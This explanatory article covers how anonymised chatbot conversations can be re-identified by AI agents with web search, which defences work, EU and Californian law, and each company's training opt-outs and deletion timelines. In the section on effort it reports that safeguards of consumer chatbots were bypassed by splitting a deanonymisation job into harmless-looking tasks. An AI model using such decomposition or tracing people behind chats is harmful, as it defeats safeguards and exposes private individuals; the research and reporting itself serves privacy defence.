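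Researchers still use those copies. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave 40 of the search histories to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and choose its own next step. They picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and left out people who had searched for their own names. Without a list of candidates, the agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers chose promising histories, this doesn't mean that a quarter of AOL's users were identifiable. But nobody had to write special software or spend days on a single user to identify these 10.

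If a chatbot company replaces Maria Keller's account identifier with a random code that stays the same for all her chats, the code works as AOL's numbers did. The company can leave out the code, but her chats may still resemble each other. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, measured how often people can be identified from this resemblance. Their attacker is the chatbot company, which holds a user's earlier chats under a known identity and receives new ones through a relay service that hides who sent them. The researchers turned each chat into an embedding, as Clio does, and one of their attacks matched every anonymous chat with the most similar earlier one.

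In WildChat, where half of the conversations contained 45 words or fewer from the user, the attacks correctly linked at least one chat for up to about 10% of the users with earlier chats. In a collection of programmers' conversations with coding assistants, the share was 50–75%, though this came from only about 30 people. Random guessing stayed below 1% in WildChat and below 5% in the programmers' collection. The attacks were less successful with older histories, and longer histories didn't always help because they also added candidates.

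To get these results, the researchers set the threshold to allow false matches for up to 10% of users with no earlier chats. If new and returning users were equally common, the attacker in the WildChat test could make as many wrong matches as correct ones. A match is therefore poor evidence against any one person, though it may be good enough for advertising.

### Matching a chat with public writing

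In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A model found 24 that mentioned published work, and an agent with web search then looked for the publications. It found the right ones for six of the 24 interviews. Some were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

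Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and knew not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But Li points out that the interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nobody would personally attribute their answers to them.

Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the people in the same interviews. Their agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about past research, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right. Only the participants could confirm the names, so the team also tested the agent on people whose identities it already knew, 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other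 direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of what each person had written. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

Adding more candidates made the task only somewhat harder. In another experiment, the attacker had to match a LinkedIn profile to the same person's Hacker News account in a fixed pool. It could abstain when unsure, and the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 90% of the answers it gave were correct. It found 68.3% of the accounts with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project about 45% with a million candidates, but no one has tested that.

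How much people had written mattered more. The team split each user's posts into two profiles, one from a general film forum and one from specialist film forums, and tried to match the profiles of 9,781 Reddit users by the films they discussed. At the same 90% threshold, the attack matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Chat histories can grow very long, so heavy users may be easier to identify.

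Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had once invited questions on Reddit, so they knew who each interview was based on. The attacker, an AI model, got one transcript and could run up to ten web searches. The best five of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of cases. Three models that anyone can download did so in 15–28% of cases without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

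The numbers were much lower for interviews with ordinary professionals. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found 43 matches that held up when checked, or 3.4%. Ko and colleagues had similar results with real ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, which had at most 12 users. They masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 conversations with private content, then gave them all to an agent at once. The agent correctly named one member of the group. For most of the other conversations, it could only narrow the author down to a broad group of people.

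### Effort, outside data and access

Effort is no longer much of an obstacle to these attacks. Li got similar results by typing requests into ordinary consumer chatbots, and avoided their safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. Safeguards make models refuse some requests, but they don't apply to models that people run on their own computers. A company could still argue that the attacks need outside data and access that a contractor reading chats doesn't have.

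To name the person behind a conversation, an attacker needs outside data about them, which can be hard to find. In Wen and Li's tests, the attacker gave the correct name 91% of the time once the right person had appeared in a search result, but even the best set-up found that person in only 53% of cases. Nearly everyone in these experiments also had a public presence, such as scientific publications or a link they had posted to their CV. Maria's practice probably has a website with her name on it, but the nurse in Norderau may have left no public trace that mentions her illness. This protection can weaken over time because people keep publishing things that match their old conversations.

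*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) identified 13 chatbot platforms that pass the title or text of conversations to tracking companies, which record what people do online. On eight of these platforms, a single tracking company received both this content and the user's registration email address, which was sometimes scrambled. That company could therefore link the conversation to a person without having to infer who wrote it.

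Access depends on who the attacker is. A contractor sees separate chats, works under rules and may not be able to copy text into another program, so they are more likely to recognise someone by chance than to trace them deliberately. However, the memory summaries that OpenAI shows its reviewers supply facts that the chat lacks. The chatbot company has the original chats and the account records, so only its own rules and the law keep it from looking up the writer. Someone who obtains stolen or leaked chats has signed no confidentiality agreement and can study them for as long as they like.

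### Defences and what they cost

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested different ways of rewriting 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had already traced to a person or a small group. They then used three models to try to trace the rewritten interviews. The table shows the results for the model that identified the most people overall. To measure how useful the rewritten text remained, they combined facts about each person with facts about what that person said, and counted how many of the 4,758 combinations another model could still recover from it.

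| Defence | Identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, dates and similar items with Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model with a short instruction | 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight personal attributes | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 140 | 10 | 59.3% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |

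AURA first uses a model with web search to look for details that could identify the person, such as an unusual project. It then masks those details, fills the gaps with vaguer wording and keeps the version that reveals the least. With so few interviews, the difference between 7 and 12 could be due to chance, but AURA also did better than repeated rewriting against the other two attackers.

The last two rows show results for differential privacy applied to each word. At ε = 10, nobody was identifiable because almost no readable text remained. At ε = 140, the text was partly usable, but the mathematical guarantee is too loose to matter in practice, so any remaining protection comes from the garbled wording.

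Wen and Li also found that masking worked poorly when they ran 12 attackers on 143 of their artificial interviews. It reduced the average success rate from 75% to 62%, and at least one attacker still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones brought the average down to 34%. Some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. But false details make the text useless for many purposes, since nobody can judge an answer about Maria's ferritin if the value in the question is invented.

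Another option is to instruct the attacker's model not to identify anyone. This lowered the average to 22%, but in 37% of the cases where the model withheld a name, its searches had already found that name. Ko and colleagues tested the effects of such an instruction using pairs of small data tables that had one person in common. When a user asked for a particular person, the instruction cut the success rate of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 from 98% to 3%, but its score for completing the assigned task also fell, from 0.99 to 0.45. The task score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell far less, from 0.87 to 0.82. An attacker who runs a downloaded model can leave the instruction out.

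Pham and colleagues found that neither changing the writing style nor scrubbing identifiers did much to prevent chats from being linked. They counted a user as identified if a single chat was linked correctly, so a defence has to work on every chat the person writes.

### What the law counts as identifiable

*EDPS v SRB*, the EU court ruling on pseudonymised data, arose from the failure of Spain's Banco Popular. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, put the bank into resolution, an alternative to ordinary insolvency, and sold it to Banco Santander. The SRB later asked the former shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key linking codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS),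 which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them, but a lower court did not.

On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that a personal opinion is information about its author, because it expresses what that person thinks. The coded comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. Whether they were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether the codes really prevented it from identifying who wrote them, including by comparing the comments with other information. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

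The Court assessed the duty to inform people from the SRB's position at the time of collection, so Deloitte's ability to identify them made no difference.

Under the GDPR's preamble, whether a means of identification is reasonably likely to be used depends partly on its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. Tracing the author of a chat might once have taken days, but in the experiments a search took four minutes and cost less than a dollar. This makes it harder for anyone who receives coded chats to argue that nobody would trace the writers, at least those with a public profile.

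The EDPB's January 2025 draft guidelines on pseudonymisation tell a company to decide who should be unable to identify the people in its data, and then to consider what else those parties could find out, including from public social media posts. Besides removing names, the company may have to delete other details or make them less precise. The guidelines predate the ruling and treat coded data as personal more readily than the Court does.

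In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient has such means. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said went well beyond the Court's case law. The change would matter most to companies that receive chats without names and pass them on.

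California's Consumer Privacy Act instead treats information as deidentified if no one can reasonably use it to infer something about a particular consumer or link it to one, and if the business that holds it meets three conditions. The business must take reasonable measures to keep the information from being associated with a person or household, publicly promise not to re-identify it, and bind anyone who receives it by contract to the same rules. This may well be why OpenAI's US privacy policy includes such a promise.

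So California regulates the holder's behaviour as well as the data. In the EU, a holder's promise not to identify people can make identification less likely, but it isn't a formal part of the test. The two laws would often agree, because data that fail the first part of California's definition fail regardless of what the holder promises. "The only vet in Westerholm" probably fails under both, since a web search for vets in Westerholm would find her.

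## Which conversations are used for training, and what does opting out change?

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user objects. Anthropic asks Claude users to choose, and Microsoft no longer trains its main models on chats from the current Copilot app. Opting out keeps most of a person's later chats out of future models, but it generally doesn't cover chats that the user sends in with feedback or that the company needs for safety work.

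### The rules for personal accounts

The table shows the rules for adults who sign in with a personal account. Most of it comes from the companies' help pages, including OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and an older set of answers from Grok's maker, xAI (2025). Companies revise these pages often, so each row has a date.

| Assistant and date | Trains by default | Where the control is | Reaches past chats | What the user loses |
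|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2026 | Yes | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | No, new chats only | Nothing; history stays |
| Claude, 2026 | User chooses at sign-up | Settings, Privacy, "Help improve our AI models" | Yes, for later training runs | Nothing that Anthropic mentions |
| Gemini, October 2026 | Yes | Gemini Apps activity, "Keep activity" | No, future chats only | Saved history, some connected apps, tasks in a remote browser |
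| Copilot, current app, August 2026 | No | No training setting | – | – |
| Copilot, older app, August 2026 | Yes, in most countries | Privacy settings, one switch for conversations and one for voice | No, future chats only | Nothing; personalisation can stay on |
| Grok app and website, May 2025 | Yes | Settings, Data (Data Controls on phones), "Improve the model" | No, new chats only | Nothing that xAI mentions |
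| Meta AI, undated | Yes | Only a command, /reset-ai, which deletes a chat | Yes, by deleting them | The AI's copy of the chat |

Opting out of training may not cover past chats. Suppose Maria Keller asks a chatbot about her ferritin in March and turns training off in June. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, opting out of training on Claude also excludes previously stored chats from future training, so her March question would be left out of a run that begins in July. OpenAI promises only to exclude new conversations. On that wording, it could still train a model on the March chat next year, and Maria's only recourse would be to delete the chat.

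The current Copilot app is the only assistant in the table that doesn't use chats to train foundation models, the large general models that assistants run on. Microsoft says it excludes prompts, responses and the contents of files from this training in the updated app, which it released on 18 August 2026. Microsoft doesn't rule out using them to train a smaller model, such as one that detects abuse.

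Depending on the user's settings, Microsoft may still use chats to choose which ads appear in Copilot and what Bing and the news site MSN show. In Microsoft's example, someone who discusses holiday ideas with Copilot may then see matching content on Bing and MSN. The "One shared experience" setting controls whether chats affect Bing and MSN, and a separate setting controls personalised ads. A person who chose Copilot because it doesn't train on chats might want to check both settings.

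The evidence on Meta is weaker. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says in an undated guide that Meta trains its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts and offers no opt-out for them. For chats with the AI on Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp, the guide gives only the /reset-ai command, which doesn't cover later chats, so a user would have to type it after every sensitive one. People in the EU can also use their legal right to object.

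The effect of signing out varies by company. Microsoft doesn't train on chats from people who aren't signed in to the older Copilot app. ChatGPT offers signed-out users the same training switch as everyone else but stores the choice in the browser, so they presumably have to set it again on another device. xAI may keep signed-out users' Grok chats "on an anonymous basis" and, outside the EU and UK, gives them no way to opt out of training, so someone who signs out for privacy can lose that control.

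### Google's combined setting

OpenAI's switch controls training without affecting chat history, but Google's Keep activity setting controls both. If Maria turns off Keep activity, her future Gemini chats won't be used for training, but they also won't appear in her history. Gemini uses the last 24 hours of a chat to follow the conversation, and after that she can't return to it.

She also loses features while Keep activity is off. Gemini can't search her Gmail or other Google Workspace apps, or carry out tasks in a remote browser, such as filling in forms on a website. Calls, messages and WhatsApp still work from an Android phone, but calling and messaging stop working on a smartwatch. If she turns the setting back on, Google restores Gemini's access to the apps she had connected before.

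This design is easy to understand, because a company can hardly train for years on a chat it soon deletes. But saving a chat for the user and training on it are separate uses, and OpenAI lets users save chats without allowing training on them. Gemini has no setting for users who want help with email but don't want to contribute training data. The most useful features require the less private option, which probably keeps some people from opting out.

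An additional setting, off by default, lets Google train on audio recordings and on the videos and screens that people share in live conversations. Once someone turns it on, it also covers recordings already in their activity. Transcripts of these conversations fall under Keep activity, so Google may train on them by default, but not on the audio.

### What an opt-out leaves open

Feedback is the exception to an opt-out that users are most likely to trigger by accident. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may all still train on feedback after a user opts out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation but removes the user ID before using it. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied that content into the chat.

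Google's exception is broader. When Keep activity is off and a user sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploads and data from connected apps in those chats. If Maria uploads a lab report to ask about her blood test in the morning, then presses thumbs down on a soup recipe that evening, the lab report could go to Google's reviewers along with the recipe. Engineers need context to understand a complaint, but the lab report would do little to help them understand a complaint about a recipe.

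Some OpenAI products have their own settings. Voice mode has a separate control for sharing data. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting called "Include environments", which controls whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the agent's working environment. Neither the main ChatGPT switch nor a request through OpenAI's privacy portal changes this setting. A programmer who has opted out in ChatGPT should check it too, since a project folder can contain other people's data as well as code.

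OpenAI's Trusted Access programmes have no such switch. They allow more sensitive work, and one of them, Daybreak Blue, involves cybersecurity. During Daybreak sessions on a personal account, OpenAI may use the content to improve its models even if the user has turned training off. OpenAI says this helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse, which is plausible because the same request can come from someone defending a network or someone attacking it. The exception affects few people, but they may well be handling unusually sensitive material. The ordinary setting applies outside these sessions.

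Opting out doesn't stop Anthropic or Google from using chats for safety work. Anthropic may use chats flagged by its classifiers to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the rules on misuse. Google still uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, including through human review. Classifiers make mistakes, so a harmless question about overdoses can be used to train safety models against the user's wishes. If a company let people opt out of safety checks, the people it most wanted to check would be the first to opt out. This is a stronger argument for checking chats for misuse than for training on the chats that are flagged.

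Opting out also doesn't stop Google from turning chats into anonymised data. Google doesn't explain in its privacy notice whether this data is a set of counts or a collection of edited chats, which would matter more.

Anthropic warns that opting out doesn't remove chats from training runs that have already started. Users can't see when a run starts, so if Maria turns training off on a Tuesday, she can't tell whether the company assembled the data for its next model on Monday.

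Grok inside the social network X has one more exception to the opt-out. X says that when Grok powers a feature such as recommendations, opting out doesn't stop the deployed model from learning through normal use. This probably means that the feature adapts to what a person clicks on, not that X retrains the underlying model, but a user could easily read it either way.

### Temporary chats

A temporary chat opts a single conversation out of training. The user chooses it before typing anything, and it overrides the account's general training setting. This suits Maria if she doesn't mind OpenAI training on her recipes but doesn't want it to train on her blood test.

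In ChatGPT, she must also decide at the start whether to personalise the temporary chat, which lets it draw on what ChatGPT already remembers about her. Neither kind of temporary chat adds new memories. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, she can later save the chat to her history, where it becomes a regular chat under her account's usual settings. If she has left training on, OpenAI may then train on her question about ferritin, even if she saved the chat only to find the answer again. She could avoid this by copying the answer into a note instead.

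Claude doesn't allow this conversion. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* explains that users can't save an incognito chat to their history or reopen it after closing it. This prevents people from changing a chat's status without thinking, but anyone who closes the chat too early loses the answer. Incognito chats don't use Claude's memory, though Claude still has access to the user's personal preferences and writing styles. On a company's Team or Enterprise plan, the account's owners can include incognito chats in a data export, so the chats aren't hidden from an employer.

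Gemini's temporary chats and Grok's Private Chats also stay out of training. None of these modes controls what happens to data after it leaves the company. For example, some GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT built by other people, send information to an outside service. OpenAI warns that this service may keep the data longer and use it for other purposes, even when the chat is temporary.

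People easily confuse temporary chats with the general opt-out. ABC News' *One Tech Tip*, an August 2024 guide, explained that chats stay in a ChatGPT user's history after an opt-out, but in the next sentence called them temporary chats that OpenAI keeps for 30 days. If a news organisation can make this mistake, many users probably do too.

### How the defaults moved

OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' conversations from early on, and people who objected at first had to submit a separate request. In April 2023 it added a setting that it hoped would be easier. The setting turned off chat history and training together, so anyone who opted out this way had to give up their record of past conversations.

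The technology site Beebom criticised this, writing that opting out "feels punitive" and that refusing training need not mean losing chat history. OpenAI's privacy portal already let users refuse training and keep their history, but they had to find the portal through a help page. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that OpenAI separated the two choices in the app's own settings on 1 May 2024. The default stayed the same, but users could now opt out in the app without giving up their history.

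Other companies were beginning to train on more of their users' data. ABC News reported that X had "quietly activated" a setting for Grok. In August 2024, Microsoft announced in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that it would soon start training on consumer data from Copilot, Bing and MSN, including how people interact with ads.

Microsoft then changed its terms in ways that users could easily have missed. In December 2025, it said that opting out would exclude a user's "past, present, and future conversations" and would take effect across its systems within 30 days. It also said that it never trained its Copilot models on uploaded files. By August 2026, Microsoft promised to exclude only future conversations for the older app. It had also added uploaded images and files to its list of training data, after steps to remove identifying details. Users who read the 2025 terms and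 left training on had therefore agreed to let Microsoft use less of their data than the 2026 terms allowed.

Microsoft moved in the opposite direction with the new Copilot app. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, compared two versions of Microsoft's privacy statement. The July version told Copilot users in some markets that their data could help train AI models unless they opted out. The September version doesn't include that sentence. Removing it doesn't commit Microsoft to leaving the data out of training, so the statement about foundation models on Microsoft's help page matters more. But Microsoft can rewrite both pages, as it had just done with the privacy statement.

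### Anthropic's change in 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic was the exception among the large companies because it didn't train on consumer chats unless a user had expressly agreed. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025), it announced that it would ask users of its free and paid personal plans, including those who wrote software with Claude Code, whether it could train on their chats. Business, government and education customers kept their old terms.

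New users make the choice when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up with the new terms, a button to accept them and a toggle for training. The toggle was already on, so anyone who accepted without touching it agreed to training. Anthropic moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October, after which people had to choose before they could keep using Claude. The new rule covered only new chats and old ones the user resumed. Anyone who agreed to training also let Anthropic keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days.

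Anthropic gave two main reasons for training on real conversations. Doing so would improve its models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate, so that they flag fewer harmless chats. Both reasons are plausible. For example, a classifier trained without examples of how nurses and vets talk about drugs will probably mislabel some of them as addicts or dealers.

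Critics focused on the pop-up's default setting. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025) described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler was writing for Open Terms Archive, which records changes in online terms, and noted that the move put Anthropic alongside other large AI companies whose similar practices had raised concerns about users' agency. When TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, Anthropic pointed to its announcement. In *Anthropic users face a new choice*, Loizos (2025) suspected that the company made the change because it needed data to compete with OpenAI and Google.

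These motives are compatible, since better models are also more competitive. The design of the pop-up is harder to defend than the decision to ask. Anthropic did better than companies that changed a setting without showing users a screen, and users could refuse with one click and keep using Claude. But since everyone had to see the pop-up anyway, Anthropic could have left the toggle unset and made people choose yes or no. It would have gathered less data but had much stronger grounds for saying that the people who contributed had wanted to.

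### The Stanford study of privacy policies

King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University made the broadest comparison of these practices in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). They collected the privacy policies and related documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Using a list of questions based mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, they recorded what each company disclosed about collecting, storing and training on chats.

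All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some appeared to keep chats indefinitely. The policies generally did not rule out training on uploaded files or on sensitive information in chats, such as health details. Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. King and colleagues found that the policies often left out essential information. They recommended that companies ask for active consent before training on chats and filter out personal information by default.

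The word "appeared" matters because the researchers studied what companies wrote and couldn't inspect the training data. A company could do less than its policy allows, or more. Vague wording also makes the comparison less certain, because two people may read the same sentence differently. The study used American companies and a Californian law, so it doesn't show which extra rights apply to a user in Germany, for example. It also didn't cover xAI.

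Its main finding is already partly out of date. Microsoft's statement about the current Copilot app means that "all six" no longer holds, at least for foundation models. Anthropic's inclusion also needs qualifying, because it asks each user to choose, although it preselected the answer for existing users. The complaint about missing information holds up better. Google still doesn't explain what "anonymised data" includes, even though its help pages now run to many thousands of words.

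### Do users know about the control?

An opt-out protects only people who know it exists. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in 2024. About a third used a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least once a week. Most of these users didn't know that companies could train on their data, or that they could opt out.

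Half of them said they removed personal details from what they entered, and most said they didn't share sensitive data. They may have been less careful than they said, because people forget what they have typed and may not think of pasting in a letter for translation as sharing data. Translation requests in WildChat often contained identifiers.

Interviews give some idea of why awareness is low. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, studied real ChatGPT conversations and interviewed 19 users of such assistants. The participants weighed privacy against usefulness and convenience, but often misunderstood how the systems handled their data. The researchers partly blamed the interface design. Nineteen interviews can't show how common such misunderstandings are. The interviews also took place when opting out in ChatGPT still meant losing one's history, so some of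 the reluctance they found may have faded.

The share of users who opt out would be the most useful figure to have, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't give it on the help pages that explain their switches in detail. It would be hard to interpret anyway, because some users who object to training don't know they can opt out. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of users know about the switch and that half of all users would object to training if asked. If awareness and objection are unrelated, and everyone who knows and objects uses the switch, 20% opt out. The company could then report that 80% of its users are content, although 30% of all users object but don't know they can opt out. The opt-out rate would understate objection in this way whenever awareness is well below 100%.

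### Should people have to opt in?

Companies have a real argument for training by default, which is that people who opt in differ from other users. If only enthusiasts opted in, a company might get many chats about programming and few from anxious patients or people who write in a less common language, and its model would then serve those people worse. Microsoft made a version of this argument for the older Copilot, saying that more varied conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references.

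The amount of data is less of a problem, at least for the largest companies. If 2% of a company's 100 million users opted in and each had 50 chats a year, it would collect 100 million chats a year. At the same rates, a start-up with 100,000 users would collect only 100,000. An opt-in rule could therefore help the companies that are already big, a drawback that privacy advocates don't always consider. A company of either size can also pay people for conversations or invite groups missing from its data, though this takes money and paid conversations may be less natural.

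If most people leave the training setting alone, that is weak evidence that they don't mind, though supporters of training by default can also cite it. In an online experiment, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to agree, and 96% agreed when they had to tick a box to refuse. People might take more care over medical conversations, which matter more than emails about surveys. Still, if a default can double the rate of agreement, we can infer little about what someone wants from a setting they haven't changed.

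The best argument for opt-in is that wrongly leaving training off is easier to correct than wrongly leaving it on. If training is off and Maria would have been happy to contribute, she can turn it on later. The company will have missed some of her chats, but the loss from any one person is real but tiny, and it can often find similar chats elsewhere. If training is on and she would have objected, opting out keeps her later chats out but doesn't change the models already trained on her earlier ones.

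How much the default setting matters depends on how likely training is to expose someone. If a company reliably removed identities and its models never repeated rare details, a wrong default would do little harm beyond ignoring people's wishes. But filters miss things, and identifying facts such as "the only vet in Westerholm" get past them without being counted as errors. I think companies should have to ask before training on chats about health.

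Google already uses voice recordings to improve its services only with the user's consent, but its default allows training on transcripts. There is a case for treating recordings with more care than text because a voice can reveal who is speaking, though the transcript of Maria reading out her name, her town and her ferritin level identifies her just as well.

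## What is erased when a user deletes a chat, and what remains?

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history at once and, at OpenAI and Anthropic, from the company's main storage within 30 days. Copies that the company has flagged, sent to reviewers or already separated from the account can last for years. A court can also order a company to keep deleted chats, and one such order applied to ChatGPT for more than four months in 2025.

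### From the screen to the last backup

When Maria Keller deletes her chat about ferritin, the app usually marks it as deleted in a database and stops showing it to her, but doesn't erase anything yet. The company can still undo the deletion, which helps if a software fault or an intruder deletes the wrong chats.

Next, a program deletes the marked chats from each place the service stores them. A large service keeps the same chat in several places, such as the main database, copies of that database in other data centres, the index that lets Maria search for "ferritin", and the file store that holds her lab report. OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves 30 days for this step. Google's general retention policy allows about two months, which can include a month for recovering data that someone removed by mistake.

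A deleted chat disappears from backups last. Each backup is a snapshot of many people's data, and removing a single chat from it is slow and may damage the rest, so companies normally wait for the whole snapshot to expire. Suppose a company makes a backup every night and keeps it for 30 days. If it deletes Maria's chat from main storage on 3 March, the chat stays in the 2 March backup until 1 April. If the company restores that backup before then, the chat comes back and the company must delete it again.

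Google's policy allows up to six months for deleting data from backups. OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats from its "systems" within 30 days, and Anthropic promises to remove them from its "back-end storage systems" in the same period. It is unclear whether either deadline covers backups.

A faster method is to encrypt each user's chats with a separate key and destroy the key when the user leaves. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups. It doesn't affect copies the company made in readable form for other purposes, such as training.

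### Chats, memories and accounts

Deleting a chat may not delete the information the assistant saved from it. ChatGPT's memory settings are separate from its chat controls, so Maria should check both if she doesn't want ChatGPT to mention her iron level next month. In Gemini, deleting a past chat stops Gemini from using it to personalise answers, but instructions she asked Gemini to save remain until she deletes them too. Gemini's remote browser has its own delete button. Google also warns that if she deletes an email Gemini has read in Gmail, Gemini's answers may not change for days.

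Deleting an account has broader effects than deleting a chat. At OpenAI, it ends access to ChatGPT and the API, and after 30 days the user can open a new account with the same email address. OpenAI also removes a consumer's phone number after 30 days, unless it had disabled the account for breaking its rules. But each phone number can verify the first API key for at most three accounts, and deleting an account doesn't reset that limit, so OpenAI seems to keep some trace of the number's use.

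Google keeps certain records, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until the person deletes their entire Google Account. For most people, that would also mean losing their email and photos.

### Erasure requests and their deadlines

An erasure request is a formal demand under privacy law that a company delete a person's data. It can cover data that users can't delete themselves, such as server logs and emails to customer support. The company must also pass the request on to contractors that hold copies. OpenAI accepts such requests by email or through its privacy portal.

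The GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act both give people this right, but the details differ. The table uses the example of a request that Maria sends on 1 February 2027.

| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One month: 1 March 2027 | 45 days: 18 March 2027 |
| With an extension | Two more months: 1 May 2027 | 45 more days: 2 May 2027 |
| Backups | No separate rule | May wait until the company restores or next uses the backup |
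| De-identifying instead of erasing | Only if the result is anonymous | Counts as deletion |
| Main exceptions | Free expression, legal duties, public health, some research, legal claims | Security, fixing faults, free speech, legal duties, some research, internal uses the person would expect |

A company that extends the deadline must tell the person before the original deadline passes. In California, it must also confirm receipt of the request within ten business days.

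The GDPR right to erasure applies only on certain grounds, usually that the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, that the person has withdrawn consent, or that the person objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. If Maria deletes a chat that OpenAI kept only to show it to her, the first ground clearly applies. A company that keeps a flagged chat to investigate misuse has a better argument for refusing.

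California's exception for expected internal uses is broad enough that a company could try to justify many uses under it, though most users probably don't expect a chat to stay in use after they delete it. The row on de-identifying matters more for chatbots. California lets a company comply with a deletion request by removing whatever links the data to the person, as long as the result meets the state's definition of deidentified information. In Europe, a chat from "the only vet in Westerholm" is still personal data even without Maria's name, so the company has to erase it unless an exception applies.

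### One chat at three companies

Suppose Maria asks about her ferritin on 4 January 2027, any feedback, flagging or human review happens that same day, and she deletes the chat on 1 February. The table shows the latest date each copy should disappear under the companies' published rules. "Not stated" means the company's main retention rules give no separate period for that copy.

| Copy | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
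|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 |
| Main storage | 3 March 2027 | 3 March 2027 | About 1 April 2027 |
| Backups | Not stated | Not stated | About 1 August 2027 |
| Text of a flagged chat | Not stated | 4 January 2029 | Not stated |
| Chat that a reviewer has read | Not stated | Not stated | 4 January 2030 |
| Chat sent with feedback | Not stated | 4 January 2032 | 4 January 2030 |
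| De-identified copy for training | Not stated | 4 January 2032 | Not stated |
| Safety score | Not stated | 4 January 2034 | Not stated |

If Maria's question was harmless, nobody reviewed it, and she didn't allow training, probably only the first three rows apply. The later dates apply to a minority of chats, but users often can't tell which ones. Nobody tells Maria if a reviewer has read her question or a classifier has mistaken it for something dangerous.

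Anthropic keeps the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety score for up to seven. If Maria, a vet, asked about the fatal dose of a sedative for cattle and a classifier flagged the chat, the score could remain for five years after the text was deleted, when nobody could reread her question to see that she had a good reason to ask it.

It is harder to tell when OpenAI will delete a chat, because it makes exceptions for chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and for chats that it must keep for security or legal reasons, without giving an end date for either. Anthropic publishes longer retention periods, but they have definite lengths. All three companies may keep data longer when the law requires it.

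If Maria never deletes the chat, Google deletes it after 18 months by default, on 4 July 2028. She can change this period to 3 or 36 months, or turn off automatic deletion. If Keep activity is off or she uses a temporary chat, Google keeps the conversation with her account for 72 hours, until 7 January 2027, unless she sends feedback. A temporary chat in ChatGPT could remain on OpenAI's servers until 3 February.

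### Why an unlinked copy is hard to erase

Google keeps reviewed chats after a user deletes them, and OpenAI exempts de-identified chats from deletion. These chats no longer carry the account identifier, which protects Maria from a curious reviewer, but the company may also be unable to find the copy when she presses delete.

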